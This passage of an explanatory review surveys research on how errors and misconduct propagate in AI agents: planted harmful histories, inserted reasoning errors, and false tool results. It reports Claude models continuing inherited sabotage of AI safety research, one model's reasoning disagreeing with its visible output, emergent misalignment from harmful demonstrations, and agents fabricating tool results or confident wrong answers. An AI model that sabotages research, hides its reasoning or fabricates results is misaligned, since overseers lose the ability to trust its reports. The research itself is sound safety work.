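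Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. Another possible reason is that less of the previous agent's work survives. Patients leave the queue when doctors see them, and the agent can reorder those who remain, so nothing accumulates the way a portfolio does over 30 steps. The hospital test also shows that low drift isn't always desirable, because an agent that kept to its goal made critically ill people wait.

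### Harmful steps in the history

Safety training gives a model no particular reason to stop buying green stocks, since doing so is not misconduct. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) instead tested plainly harmful histories. Each of its 100 scenarios described three bad actions already taken, such as buying a leaked exam and studying from it, and offered two safe and two unsafe next steps.

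Under neutral instructions, the leading Claude and GPT-5 models never chose an unsafe step. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one in 76% of scenarios, but in 47% when Rodríguez Salgado changed the order of the options. No run combined neutral instructions with a harmless history, so it is unclear how much of Gemini's result comes from the history.

When the instructions also asked for consistency with past behaviour, the leading Claude and GPT-5 models chose unsafe steps in 91–98% of scenarios. No model chose unsafe steps more than 8% of the time when the same request followed three safe actions, so the harm required both the request and the bad history. Smaller Claude and GPT-5 models changed much less, perhaps because they are worse at extending a pattern. These figures come from single decisions based on short summaries, with reasoning switched off where possible, so they may not apply to agents that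 think before acting and see the results of their actions.

A more realistic test found much lower rates. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested four Claude models as research agents inside a fictional AI company. None started to sabotage the research on its own. In a separate test, the models took over runs in which another model had written reasoning and actions that began the sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

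Claude Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide what it was doing. When the inherited reasoning mentioned sabotage and the model continued it, Mythos Preview's reasoning and visible output disagreed 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI does not know why Mythos Preview's rate was higher.

A model may notice that it didn't write a planted history and behave differently as a result. Kirk and colleagues found that the four models rarely noticed. However, all four could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they would in a real company. The test is still relevant to deployed systems because, as UK AISI points out, one model could inherit another's unfinished work wherever several models share a research environment.

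### Harmful answers that affect unrelated questions

Misconduct in one area can also lead to misconduct in others. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues later produced the same effect without training, by filling the context with examples of harmful answers in one narrow field. They explain it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to put the context first made the misalignment worse.

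Prompts of this type present the harmful answers as a series of questions and responses, ending with a blank for the model's own response. This format both exposes the model to harmful text and prompts it to write more. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by showing Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, either as demonstrations or as extracts from documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, most of them on other subjects.

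With the financial advice, 30.6% of answers were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6% after documents. With the sports advice, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. For example, when a user felt isolated after moving abroad, the model that had read the demonstrations recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. The gap was almost as large on the 35 questions furthest from money, danger, health and crime, so the model was not just giving more bad advice on the same subject. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers, and human raters who didn't know which version the model had seen found a similar gap.

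Liu and colleagues then presented one set of financial advice in several other ways:

| How the harmful advice appeared | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Log of an assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

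The question-and-answer layout had no effect when the label marked the answers as bad. In a separate test, asking the model to continue in the style of sensible advice of the same length produced no misaligned answers. The effect therefore needs both harmful content and a reason to treat it as an example to follow. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the highest rates could simply reflect obedience, since a model that follows a request to imitate bad advice will give bad advice.

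In a test with one set of financial advice, Gemini's rate fell from about 40% with two to eight demonstrations to 7.8% with 64, as refusals became more common. In the running-sum task, by contrast, more errors in the history led to more new errors. Safety training may help a model recognize a long series of reckless answers more easily than a long series of wrong numbers. But the longer prompts also contained different examples, so the number of demonstrations may not have caused the drop.

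Many models resisted the demonstrations. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after the financial demonstrations, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 never did. The results for these three come from only 32 answers per condition, so the true rate could be as high as about 9%.

### Histories that an agent is meant to continue

An agent always continues its history, much as a model continues a demonstration prompt that ends with an empty space. One might therefore expect agents to show the same high rates as those prompts.

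Liu and colleagues' results with real conversation histories suggest otherwise. When the harmful answers appeared as the model's own earlier turns and the user simply asked a new question, Gemini and Grok gave misaligned answers in at most 4.8% of cases. When the user asked the model to continue in the same manner, the rate rose to about 50% for Gemini and 19% to 35% for Grok. The source of the text mattered only for Grok, which almost never followed the harmful answers when they came from a tool. It takes trials of remedies to show whether labels that identify the source of each piece of context can protect agents.

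An agent's situation lies somewhere between these two conditions. Its instructions tell it to continue the task, not to keep behaving as before, but a model may not always distinguish the two. Each question in the conversations was also independent of the last, whereas the billing agent's next step builds on its previous one. If it has already altered customer records, it may have to alter more to keep the accounts consistent.

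The kind of earlier behaviour probably matters too. The leading Claude and GPT-5 models stopped when the earlier steps were obviously harmful and nobody asked for consistency, but several models in the investment fund experiment drifted from their goal even though nobody asked them to be consistent. A history of respectable choices that serve the wrong goal may be harder to resist than a history of misconduct, because it looks wrong only if the model rereads its instructions.

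Runs retrieved from memory may be riskier than the agent's current history. Liu and colleagues warn that replayed runs can set a standard for the model's behaviour if they end where the model is supposed to take over. An agent that pastes an old run into its context as a worked example recreates the format that led Gemini to give misaligned answers about 30% of the time, without being explicitly asked to imitate the examples. Presenting the run as a record to consult might avoid this, but could also make the agent less likely to learn from a good run.

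## Experiments that put errors into a model's written reasoning

The billing agent's mistakes all followed from one claim in its scratchpad, that the tests had passed. Researchers measure how much a wrong step in written reasoning affects what comes after it by writing the wrong step themselves and letting the model continue.

### Changing one step

The method comes from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, who wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer at all. Their test has four steps:

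1. The model reasons about a question and answers it.
2. A second model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning so that it contains a mistake.
3. The experimenters delete everything after that sentence, and the first model continues the reasoning from there.
4. The first model gives a final answer, which the experimenters compare with its original one.

In one question, 30% of a population own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The first model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the first model arrived at 6%, even though the question still contained the correct figure. Since 6% was not among the five options, it chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

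Lanham and colleagues tried this on eight sets of multiple-choice questions with a 175-billion-parameter model. Averaged over the possible positions of the mistake, the answer changed about half the time on algebra problems, but only about 7% of the time on easy science questions. The model could answer 96% of the science questions without any reasoning, so its answers depended little on the reasoning that contained the mistake. These rates are approximate. Some answers probably changed by chance, which would raise the rates, and there was no unedited replay for comparison. Up to a fifth of the edits may not have introduced a plausible mistake, which would lower them.

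### The answer-text confound

A simpler version of the test corrupts part of a finished solution and asks the model for the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that corrupting the last steps can do the most damage even when those steps don't matter most to the model's reasoning, because they usually include a sentence such as "The answer is 18".

Garcia gave Qwen 2.5 3B finished solutions to school mathematics problems. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third made no real difference. Garcia then removed the sentence that stated the answer and kept all the working. Corrupting the last third now lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, so most of the original effect came from damage to the stated answer.

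A second experiment varied the working and the stated answer separately. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer.

| Working | Stated answer | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

Errors in the working did little harm if the last line was right, but a wrong last line removed most of the benefit of correct working. Qwen 2.5 7B followed a false answer 59% of the time when it was placed at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when it was in a header above the question.

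The effect is weaker in some larger models. When the working was correct but the last line was wrong, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) followed the last line in 30% of cases and Qwen 2.5 32B in 1%. But Qwen3 14B did so in 48%, and the rate for a single 7-billion-parameter model ranged from 59% to 100% depending on how the problems presented the false answer. Garcia tested no model with more than 32 billion parameters.

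Written reasoning can still help a model while it is working out an answer. When Garcia interrupted Qwen 2.5 3B and demanded an answer, the model was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three steps and 56% after its full reasoning. The model needed its steps to reach an answer, but when it read a finished solution, it mostly copied the answer stated there.

This is a serious problem for studies that use finished solutions to find out which steps matter. It affects Lanham and colleagues' results less, although Garcia presents one experiment as a replication of theirs. They had the model rewrite everything after the mistake, including the answer line, so a changed answer still shows that the mistake affected what followed. The criticism applies when the altered sentence is the last one, because the edit may then change the stated answer directly. A typical solution has about four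 sentences, so this is a sizeable share of the edits. Their results are therefore still evidence that mistakes can change answers, but their comparisons between early and late mistakes are doubtful.

The confound also shows one way errors propagate. A model that gives the most weight to the latest stated conclusion will rely on the billing agent's claim that all tests pass, even though the evidence against it appears a few lines earlier.

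### The self-correction blind spot

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it can't recognise the error or because it doesn't check for one. To separate these explanations, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the error is "The answer is 3." The model objected and gave the right answer when the user wrote this, but added nothing when its own reply began with it.

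Tsui defines the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is its own instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few closed models that could be tested, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

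The stated answer is the same in both conditions, so the answer text alone can't produce the gap. A finished answer could still contribute, because ending a reply that already looks complete is natural, whereas a user's message always calls for a new reply. Part of the blind spot may therefore be a failure to keep writing. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, which makes stopping there unnatural, reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

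Tsui traces the problem to training data. In five common datasets for training assistants, the typical example contains no words like "wait" or "however" that signal a correction. In two datasets of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from the first reasoning dataset reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which is consistent with Qwen3's resistance to wrong totals when its reasoning was on. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) offers a mathematical model of why the blind spot arises.

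The network's activations also differed depending on whose message contained the error. Tsui subtracted the average difference from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B while each model processed an error in its own reply. This technique, called steering, generally made corrections more frequent. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in the same direction, so it must work in some other way.

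For an agent, the blind spot probably matters most within a single stretch of reasoning. A saved note comes back later as retrieved text, which the model might check more readily than a sentence it has just written. But Tsui compared the model's replies only with user messages, and a model may treat its own notes differently from a user's claims.

### Recovery in reasoning models

A model with a small blind spot may still fail to recover from bad reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, science and programming problems to test models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that had been trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They began each scratchpad with unhelpful text: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, or a wrong solution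 to the right question.

When Yang and colleagues asked the models to judge these passages, most easily identified the rambling and the unrelated reasoning but had great difficulty identifying the wrong solutions. When they put the same passages at the start of the models' own reasoning, accuracy fell for every kind of passage. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably with wrong solutions, but accuracy was still far lower than when the models solved the problems from scratch.

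The wrong solutions and the complete solutions to altered questions both ended with a stated answer, so copying could explain part of those losses. Copying is unlikely to explain the effect of the short irrelevant passages, because Yang and colleagues kept only the first tenth of each. These passages did more harm to larger models, which were more likely to continue with the unrelated question. In some of Garcia's tests, by contrast, larger models copied answers less.

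Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models recovered much better from a single arithmetic error. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, which earns her $18. The researchers began the scratchpad with a passage containing the error 3 + 4 = 6 and let the model continue. It concluded in the scratchpad that Janet earns $20, but in its reply to the user it wrote that 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct answer of $18.

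Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave a right answer after a wrong scratchpad on 55–77% of school mathematics problems. They openly corrected the error in the scratchpad less than 6% of the time. Qwen3 4B openly corrected it in 42.7% of cases and recovered without an open correction in another 20.1%. The models can't have recovered by copying the stated answer, because they contradicted it in their own scratchpads.

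Phan and colleagues then varied the set-up. The table gives the percentage of problems where the scratchpad was wrong but the final answer was right.

| Model | Error only | "Wait" added after the error | Scratchpad ended after the error | Question hidden | Reply must refer to the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 20.1 | 3.0 | 80.5 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| R1 8B | 55.1 | 21.8 | 67.3 | 41.4 | 31.6 |
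| R1 14B | 77.4 | 31.5 | 77.6 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
| R1 32B | 74.0 | 30.3 | 80.1 | 66.8 | 62.6 |

Phan and colleagues attribute the low figures for "Wait" to models fixing the error in the scratchpad, which takes those cases out of the count. The low figures therefore don't indicate worse performance. The models still recovered in 49–72% of cases on new problems with different numbers, so memorised answers don't explain the recoveries.

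Phan and colleagues believe the models detect the error internally without writing it down. A simpler possible explanation is that they redo the calculation when they write the solution for the user. Hiding the question was meant to rule this out, but the scratchpad still contained the facts needed to solve the problem. In the ducks example, the model visibly adds three and four again in its reply. The high recovery rates when the scratchpad ends straight after the error also fit this explanation, because the model hasn't yet built anything on the wrong sum.

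To look for an internal mechanism, the researchers compared activations during correct replies that followed wrong reasoning with those that followed right reasoning. They call the average difference a "critique vector". The logit lens, which turns activations into words, linked it to words such as "Wait" and "however" in one model and "wrongly" and "Nope" in another. Adding the vector raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy after inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. The vector clearly affects recovery, but these results don't show whether it makes the model detect the mistake or redo its sums.

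### Errors the models make themselves

Inserted errors may be easier for a model to fix than the errors it makes itself. If the inserted error is a wrong sum of three and four, a model that can solve school mathematics problems has no trouble redoing the addition. Its own errors tend to occur where it lacks skill, and it may repeat them when it tries again.

In the same study, R1 8B recovered less often from its own errors than from inserted ones. Without an inserted error, it reached a wrong conclusion in its scratchpad on 17.5% of the school mathematics problems and still gave the right answer on 1.9% of all the problems, a recovery rate of about 11%. After an inserted slip, it recovered more than half the time. The other three models recovered from 5–9% of their own wrong scratchpads, although these rates rest on very few cases. Tsui likewise found that models caught only 4.3–10.8% of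 their own uncorrected errors when the errors reappeared in a user's message. In the remaining cases, the model may not have had the knowledge to catch the error. Tests with simple inserted mistakes probably overstate how well models recover in actual use.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for traces of natural errors in a model's activations. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations, on solutions to 100 competition mathematics problems. The probe scores how likely each solution is to be wrong.

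On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen 2.5 3B had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong solution gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In four other models, the AUROC on new problems was between 0.72 and 0.85.

The model's stated confidence barely distinguished wrong solutions from correct ones, averaging 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones on a scale of 1 to 5. The text of the solution was little better for detecting errors. After only the first step of reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the text. Yuan and colleagues call this "hidden error awareness".

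The probe's signal may partly reflect how difficult the problem is. To check, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones, so the probe detects more than difficulty. The gap was much smaller in Qwen 2.5 14B (0.50 against 0.45), and the one reasoning model they tested showed no reliable gap. These comparisons used only 13 to 24 problems per model.

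They also tried to use the signal to repair the errors, in four ways:

- Steering away from the "error" direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- Choosing the attempt with the lowest error score out of 12 gave the 3B model 62% accuracy. A majority vote gave 75%, and 88% of the problems had at least one correct attempt.
- Asking for a second attempt every time lowered accuracy by 3 points. Asking only when the first attempt was actually wrong raised it by 1 point.
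- Copying activations from a correct solution into a new attempt lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and blending the two in equal parts lowered it to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal can be used to diagnose errors but plays no part in causing or correcting them. Most of their results support this, but in one variant of the last test, subtracting the error direction raised a 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. These failed repairs also don't show that every internal signal is useless for correcting errors.

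Steering did help in experiments by Tsui and by Phan and colleagues, but they derived their vectors from different comparisons and tested them mainly on inserted errors. When Phan and colleagues applied theirs to ordinary problems, accuracy changed by −1 to +7 points, and the largest gain was two extra problems out of 30. Steering can make a model use skills it already has but can't add new ones. An agent's harness might still use a probe to trigger an outside check, such as rerunning the tests.

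### Reasoning taken from another decision

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent's actions, whereas most of these experiments test a model's answers to questions. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze. At every step it saw the full map, reasoned, and moved one square.

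The researchers combined the map from one decision with the model's reasoning from another decision, in which it had made a different move. They cut the reasoning off after about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length and made the model choose a move immediately. At the 90% cut, the model's move agreed with the reasoning in 68.9% of these mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% of matched controls.

By that point the reasoning often names a move, so the result could be another case of copying a stated answer. But the borrowed reasoning had almost as much influence when it was cut off after 10%, and the first mention of a possible move typically came 30% of the way through. Across the three cuts, the model gave an average probability of 60–67% to the move from the borrowed reasoning and 13–17% to the move it had originally made with that map. Presumably it accepted the borrowed description of its position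 in the maze even though the map showed otherwise, which would make the error more a case of false information than of imitation.

Stated conclusions alone had a strong effect. Okcu and colleagues added a one-sentence claim to the agent's reasoning that it had rechecked the map and found its second-choice move to be correct. The agent switched to that move every time when it had given its original choice a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

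These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the agent had to move immediately and had no chance to notice the mismatch. But telling the agent to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its move in only 5.8% of cases.

Models are poor at noticing that someone has edited their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited half of the scratchpads of four large open reasoning models and asked the models which ones had changed. Accuracy was mostly only a little above the 50% expected from guessing when the models were warned that edits were possible, and no better than chance without the warning. The models were no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's.

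The models did best when they knew that someone had inserted a step and only had to find it. On one set of questions, they located an irrelevant step 42.5–89.5% of the time, but found deleted or reworded steps only a few per cent of the time. These results don't show how often models notice errors, because a reworded step isn't wrong and none of the edits was a deliberate mistake. The results do make it less likely that models in the other experiments behaved differently because they recognised planted reasoning. Napa and colleagues could not check this for the leading closed models, whose interfaces don't let outsiders write the beginning of a scratchpad.

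## Experiments with false tool results

A false tool result comes from outside the model, unlike planted answers, actions and reasoning, which all look like the model's own work. An agent that relies on a false tool result therefore isn't just repeating itself. It usually has good reason to trust the result, because it called the tool to learn something it didn't know or to do a calculation that a program does more reliably. Sometimes it can check the result by repeating the call, using another tool or working out the answer itself.

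In the billing case, the test report was accurate and the agent misread it. If the test program had instead returned a report saved before the change, showing "215 passed", the agent could have read it correctly and still wrongly concluded that the fix worked.

### Visible failures and plausible wrong values

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared error messages with plausible wrong values by introducing a single fault into runs of six models on 24 tasks, such as booking travel or trading shares. When a tool returned an explicit error, the models treated it as a problem in 91.3% of runs. When it returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%, they treated it as a problem in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs without a planted fault, so the wrong values raised the rate by only 32 percentage points.

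Yet the wrong values did not clearly reduce the share of runs that ended in the same state as a fault-free run. This is weak evidence that they did no harm, because two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, which makes small effects hard to detect. The comparison also covers only the state of things like files, bookings and accounts, so it would not detect a wrong figure given to the user.

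Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) graded agents' final answers in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. Across four models, 38.3% of runs with truncated data ended in a confident wrong answer, compared with 15.3% when the operating system denied access to a file. After a denial, the agents mostly said the data was unavailable or gave no result. In one run with truncated data, an agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The true total was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues count this as fabrication, although the agent invented nothing and only failed to notice that rows were missing.

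### One false result in a mathematics problem

In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave two Claude models 31 problems in algebra, calculus, number theory and arithmetic, along with tools such as a calculator and an equation solver. A hidden program replaced at most one tool result per problem with a plausible wrong one. For the equation x² − 11x + 24 = 0, for example, the solver returned the root 8 but left out 3.

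| Model | Correct with true results | Correct with one false result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% (28 of 28) | 72.4% (21 of 29) | 55.2–86.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% (31 of 31) | 81.5% (22 of 27) | 66.7–96.3% |

Both models clearly did worse after a false result, but the intervals are too wide to show that Sonnet 5 is less affected than Haiku 4.5. The instructions also required the models to compute with tools instead of by hand, which may have discouraged checking. The false result came from the first tool call in 213 of 221 cases, including the runs with extra checks described below, so the experiment provides little evidence about false results late in a task.

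When the program made the agent reconsider its answer before submitting it, both models solved every problem. When the agent could choose whether to check its answer with a second model or by another method, accuracy was 79–85%. In these set-ups, the agents got 76 of 78 problems right when they checked the result in some way and 12 of 31 when they didn't. These figures may overstate the benefit of checking, because an agent may check mainly when an error is easy to spot.

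Some of the recoveries also required no insight from the agent. The tool worked normally after its one false result, so an agent that repeated the call got the true value. This happened in 11 of the 55 runs with compulsory reconsideration.

### Recovery or just another attempt?

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) introduces ToxicBench, a benchmark in which an agent answers questions about small data tables while a program alters what the agent's tools return. For instance, if store B had the highest revenue, the tool might return the right amount with store A's name. The tables are unchanged, so the agent can still find the correct answer by checking the rows.

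ToxicBench sorts the runs in which a false result reached the agent by what the agent did next. The main categories are:

- **Blind compliance:** the agent gives the false answer without pointing out a problem or gathering new evidence.
- **Adoption after checking:** the agent gathers new evidence and still gives the false answer.
- **Recovery:** the agent points out a problem or gathers new evidence, and gives the correct answer.

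A check counts only if a later tool call produces new evidence relevant to the question, so rereading the first result or writing "verified" does not count. With a GPT model in three agent frameworks, false tool results lowered the success rate on 118 tasks by 26 to 39 percentage points.

These categories alone can't separate recovery from luck, because a repeated call that happens to return clean data also counts as a check. Tao and Yin therefore added a control in which the agent starts again without seeing its first answer. With one false result per run, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 89% of tasks in a single attempt and on all of them with a plain retry. It succeeded on 90% when the second attempt received the first answer and an instruction to verify it, and on 97% when a checklist was added. The verification instructions therefore had no measurable benefit over a plain retry. They may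 not be worse, however, because on a sample of 20 tasks the "verify" version scored 80% with the automatic scorer and 100% with human graders.

A smaller experiment on 24 tasks shows that the retry worked because it gave agents clean evidence. When the second attempt had clean evidence, agents that started again were right 48 times out of 48, and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right 47 times. When every relevant result was false, both groups were right 0 times out of 48.

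In another 1,572 runs, tools could return false results repeatedly, and 101 of these runs ended with the agent adopting a false answer after a check. In 78 of the 101, every relevant check had also returned false evidence. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered evidence, but the scorer could identify the correct answer in that evidence in only one run. So most of these agents were not ignoring a clear correction. The tables had at most 12 rows, and an agent might have more trouble finding the rows that expose an error in a large database.

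### Adoption and override rates

An agent might accept a false result only because it has no idea of the answer. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, addressed this by first asking 14 models the same questions without tools. They report two rates:

adoption rate = share of runs with a false result in which the final answer contains it

override rate = the same share, counting only questions the model gets right without the tool

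The researchers rewrote web search results to support a plausible wrong answer. They changed one main claim in the summary from the sub-agent, a second model that summarises documents. They also multiplied or divided every number the code executor printed by a fixed factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
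| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Relying on search results over training data is often sensible. For example, a model with older training data should probably accept search results that name a new German chancellor. But the override rate for search was still 53.9% on questions whose answers never change. Without searching, every model correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several switched to Albert II, a monkey, when given the altered results.

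Larger, newer models also adopted false search results. On 90 of the questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates of 49–59% and override rates of 33–40%.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. The override rate for search was 75.2% in the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B and 38.5% in the reasoning version, but reasoning made little difference for the sub-agent. Kaynar and colleagues found that confident wrong answers became 8.3 points more common when agents could not write out their reasoning. In Kraishan's experiment, by contrast, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than ordinary models from the same families.

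Models sometimes adopted a false result even when their reasoning mentioned a conflict. When two Qwen3 reasoning models adopted a false number from the code executor, their final reasoning mentioned some conflict in 88–96% of cases and included the correct value in 64–73%. One of the two models warned the user in 6.9% of these cases, and the other never did. A "conflict" could be just a rounding or formatting problem.

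Yang and colleagues also tried adding one of three instructions to the prompt. They told the model to weigh the result against its own knowledge ("compare"), to seek independent evidence when the two conflicted ("verify"), or to tell the user about conflicting claims ("disclose"). The table gives average adoption rates for six of the models.

| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
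|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

"Compare" lowered accuracy with true results by 3.3 points for search and 4.4 for the sub-agent. "Verify" did not lower it, but could hardly have helped much, since new searches also returned the false answer and the executor always applied the same factor. It might do better with a tool that fails only once.

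### One wrong argument

A tool can also mislead an agent by returning a correct result for a request the agent didn't make. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one argument in an agent's first tool call after the agent had written it. For example, if the agent asked for the weather in London, the tool received a request for Manchester and returned Manchester's weather. Gurram compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model.

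Across 1,085 pairs from seven models, the wrong argument raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 points (95% interval 18.4 to 25.5). Many agents in this test never made a valid tool call, so there was often nothing to corrupt. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and none failed validation, the error rate rose by 44.7 points (38.4 to 51.0). This larger figure is less reliable as a causal estimate because the pairs were chosen based on what happened after the change.

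The wrong argument turned 286 of 516 successes into failures. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, and in 135 of those it also gave the user figures that the correct tool result did not support. The other failures included 39 refusals, which would not mislead a user. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the scoring. When three language models judged the answers against vague descriptions of each task, the measured increase was only 2.5 points.

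An earlier version of the study gave the probability of propagation as about 0.62. Gurram withdrew that figure because the method selected runs partly by whether they had failed and often counted runs in which the altered call never happened.

### Results that no tool returned

Some agents in the same study reported results without running any tool. The share of runs where this happened ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. Gurram attributes most of these fabrications to the harness. The models often wrote a tool call and a final answer together, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness but in 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface.

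An agent that fabricates results instead of running tools can look robust to a wrong tool argument. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so the wrong argument could hardly affect it. Its error rate was about 95% with or without the change.

The runs ended as soon as the agent gave its invented answer, so they can't show what an agent would do after reading that answer back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It traced failed runs to the error that started them, and in 26% of cases that error was a fabrication, such as reporting a lookup or check the agent had never performed.

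### What the agent could check against

The experiments differ greatly in how much independent evidence the agent had. The last row of the table comes from another test by Yang and colleagues, in which seven models answered multiple-choice questions about a long text that only the sub-agent could read.

| False result | Evidence against it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One result in a mathematics problem | The agent's own calculation, or a repeated call | 19–28% of answers wrong |
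| Data table, clean second attempt | The unaltered table | 0 of 48 retries wrong |
| Data table, all relevant results false | None | 48 of 48 retries wrong |
| Code executor, always wrong | The agent's own arithmetic | 33.5% override rate |
| Web search, always wrong | The agent's memory | 56.4% override rate |
| Sub-agent's report on an unseen text | None | 94.7% adoption rate |

Only the two data-table rows come from the same tasks, so the rest of the comparison is rough. Still, agents did best when they received clean evidence, and an agent with no other source can hardly avoid being misled by a well-made false result. Similarly, *Outcome Monitors* (2026) found that warning agents about a suspicious result helped only when the warning listed tools they could use to recover.

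Models can adopt false tool results even when they are able to check them. Six models adopted a code executor's false numbers 40.2% of the time when they had called the tool themselves, but only 1.8% of the time when a user gave them the same numbers, so they were evidently able to do the arithmetic. The instruction to use the executor may explain part of the gap, because it appeared only when the tool was available.

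### How long the harm lasts

A single false result often affects the final answer as well as the next step. In Gurram's experiment, the wrong argument came in the first call, and the agents failed 55% of the tasks they otherwise solved, although they would have failed some of these on a second attempt even without the error. In the mathematics problems, one false result led to a wrong final answer about a quarter of the time.

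These tasks are short, however. An attempt in ToxicBench averaged between two and three tool calls, so the figures can't be extended to an agent that works for hundreds of steps. The evidence from longer runs is only correlational. In software engineering tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that 40.4% of the steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of those that followed a correct one. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step never recovered after the first error. Both results cover errors of every kind, and harder tasks could produce the same pattern without any propagation.

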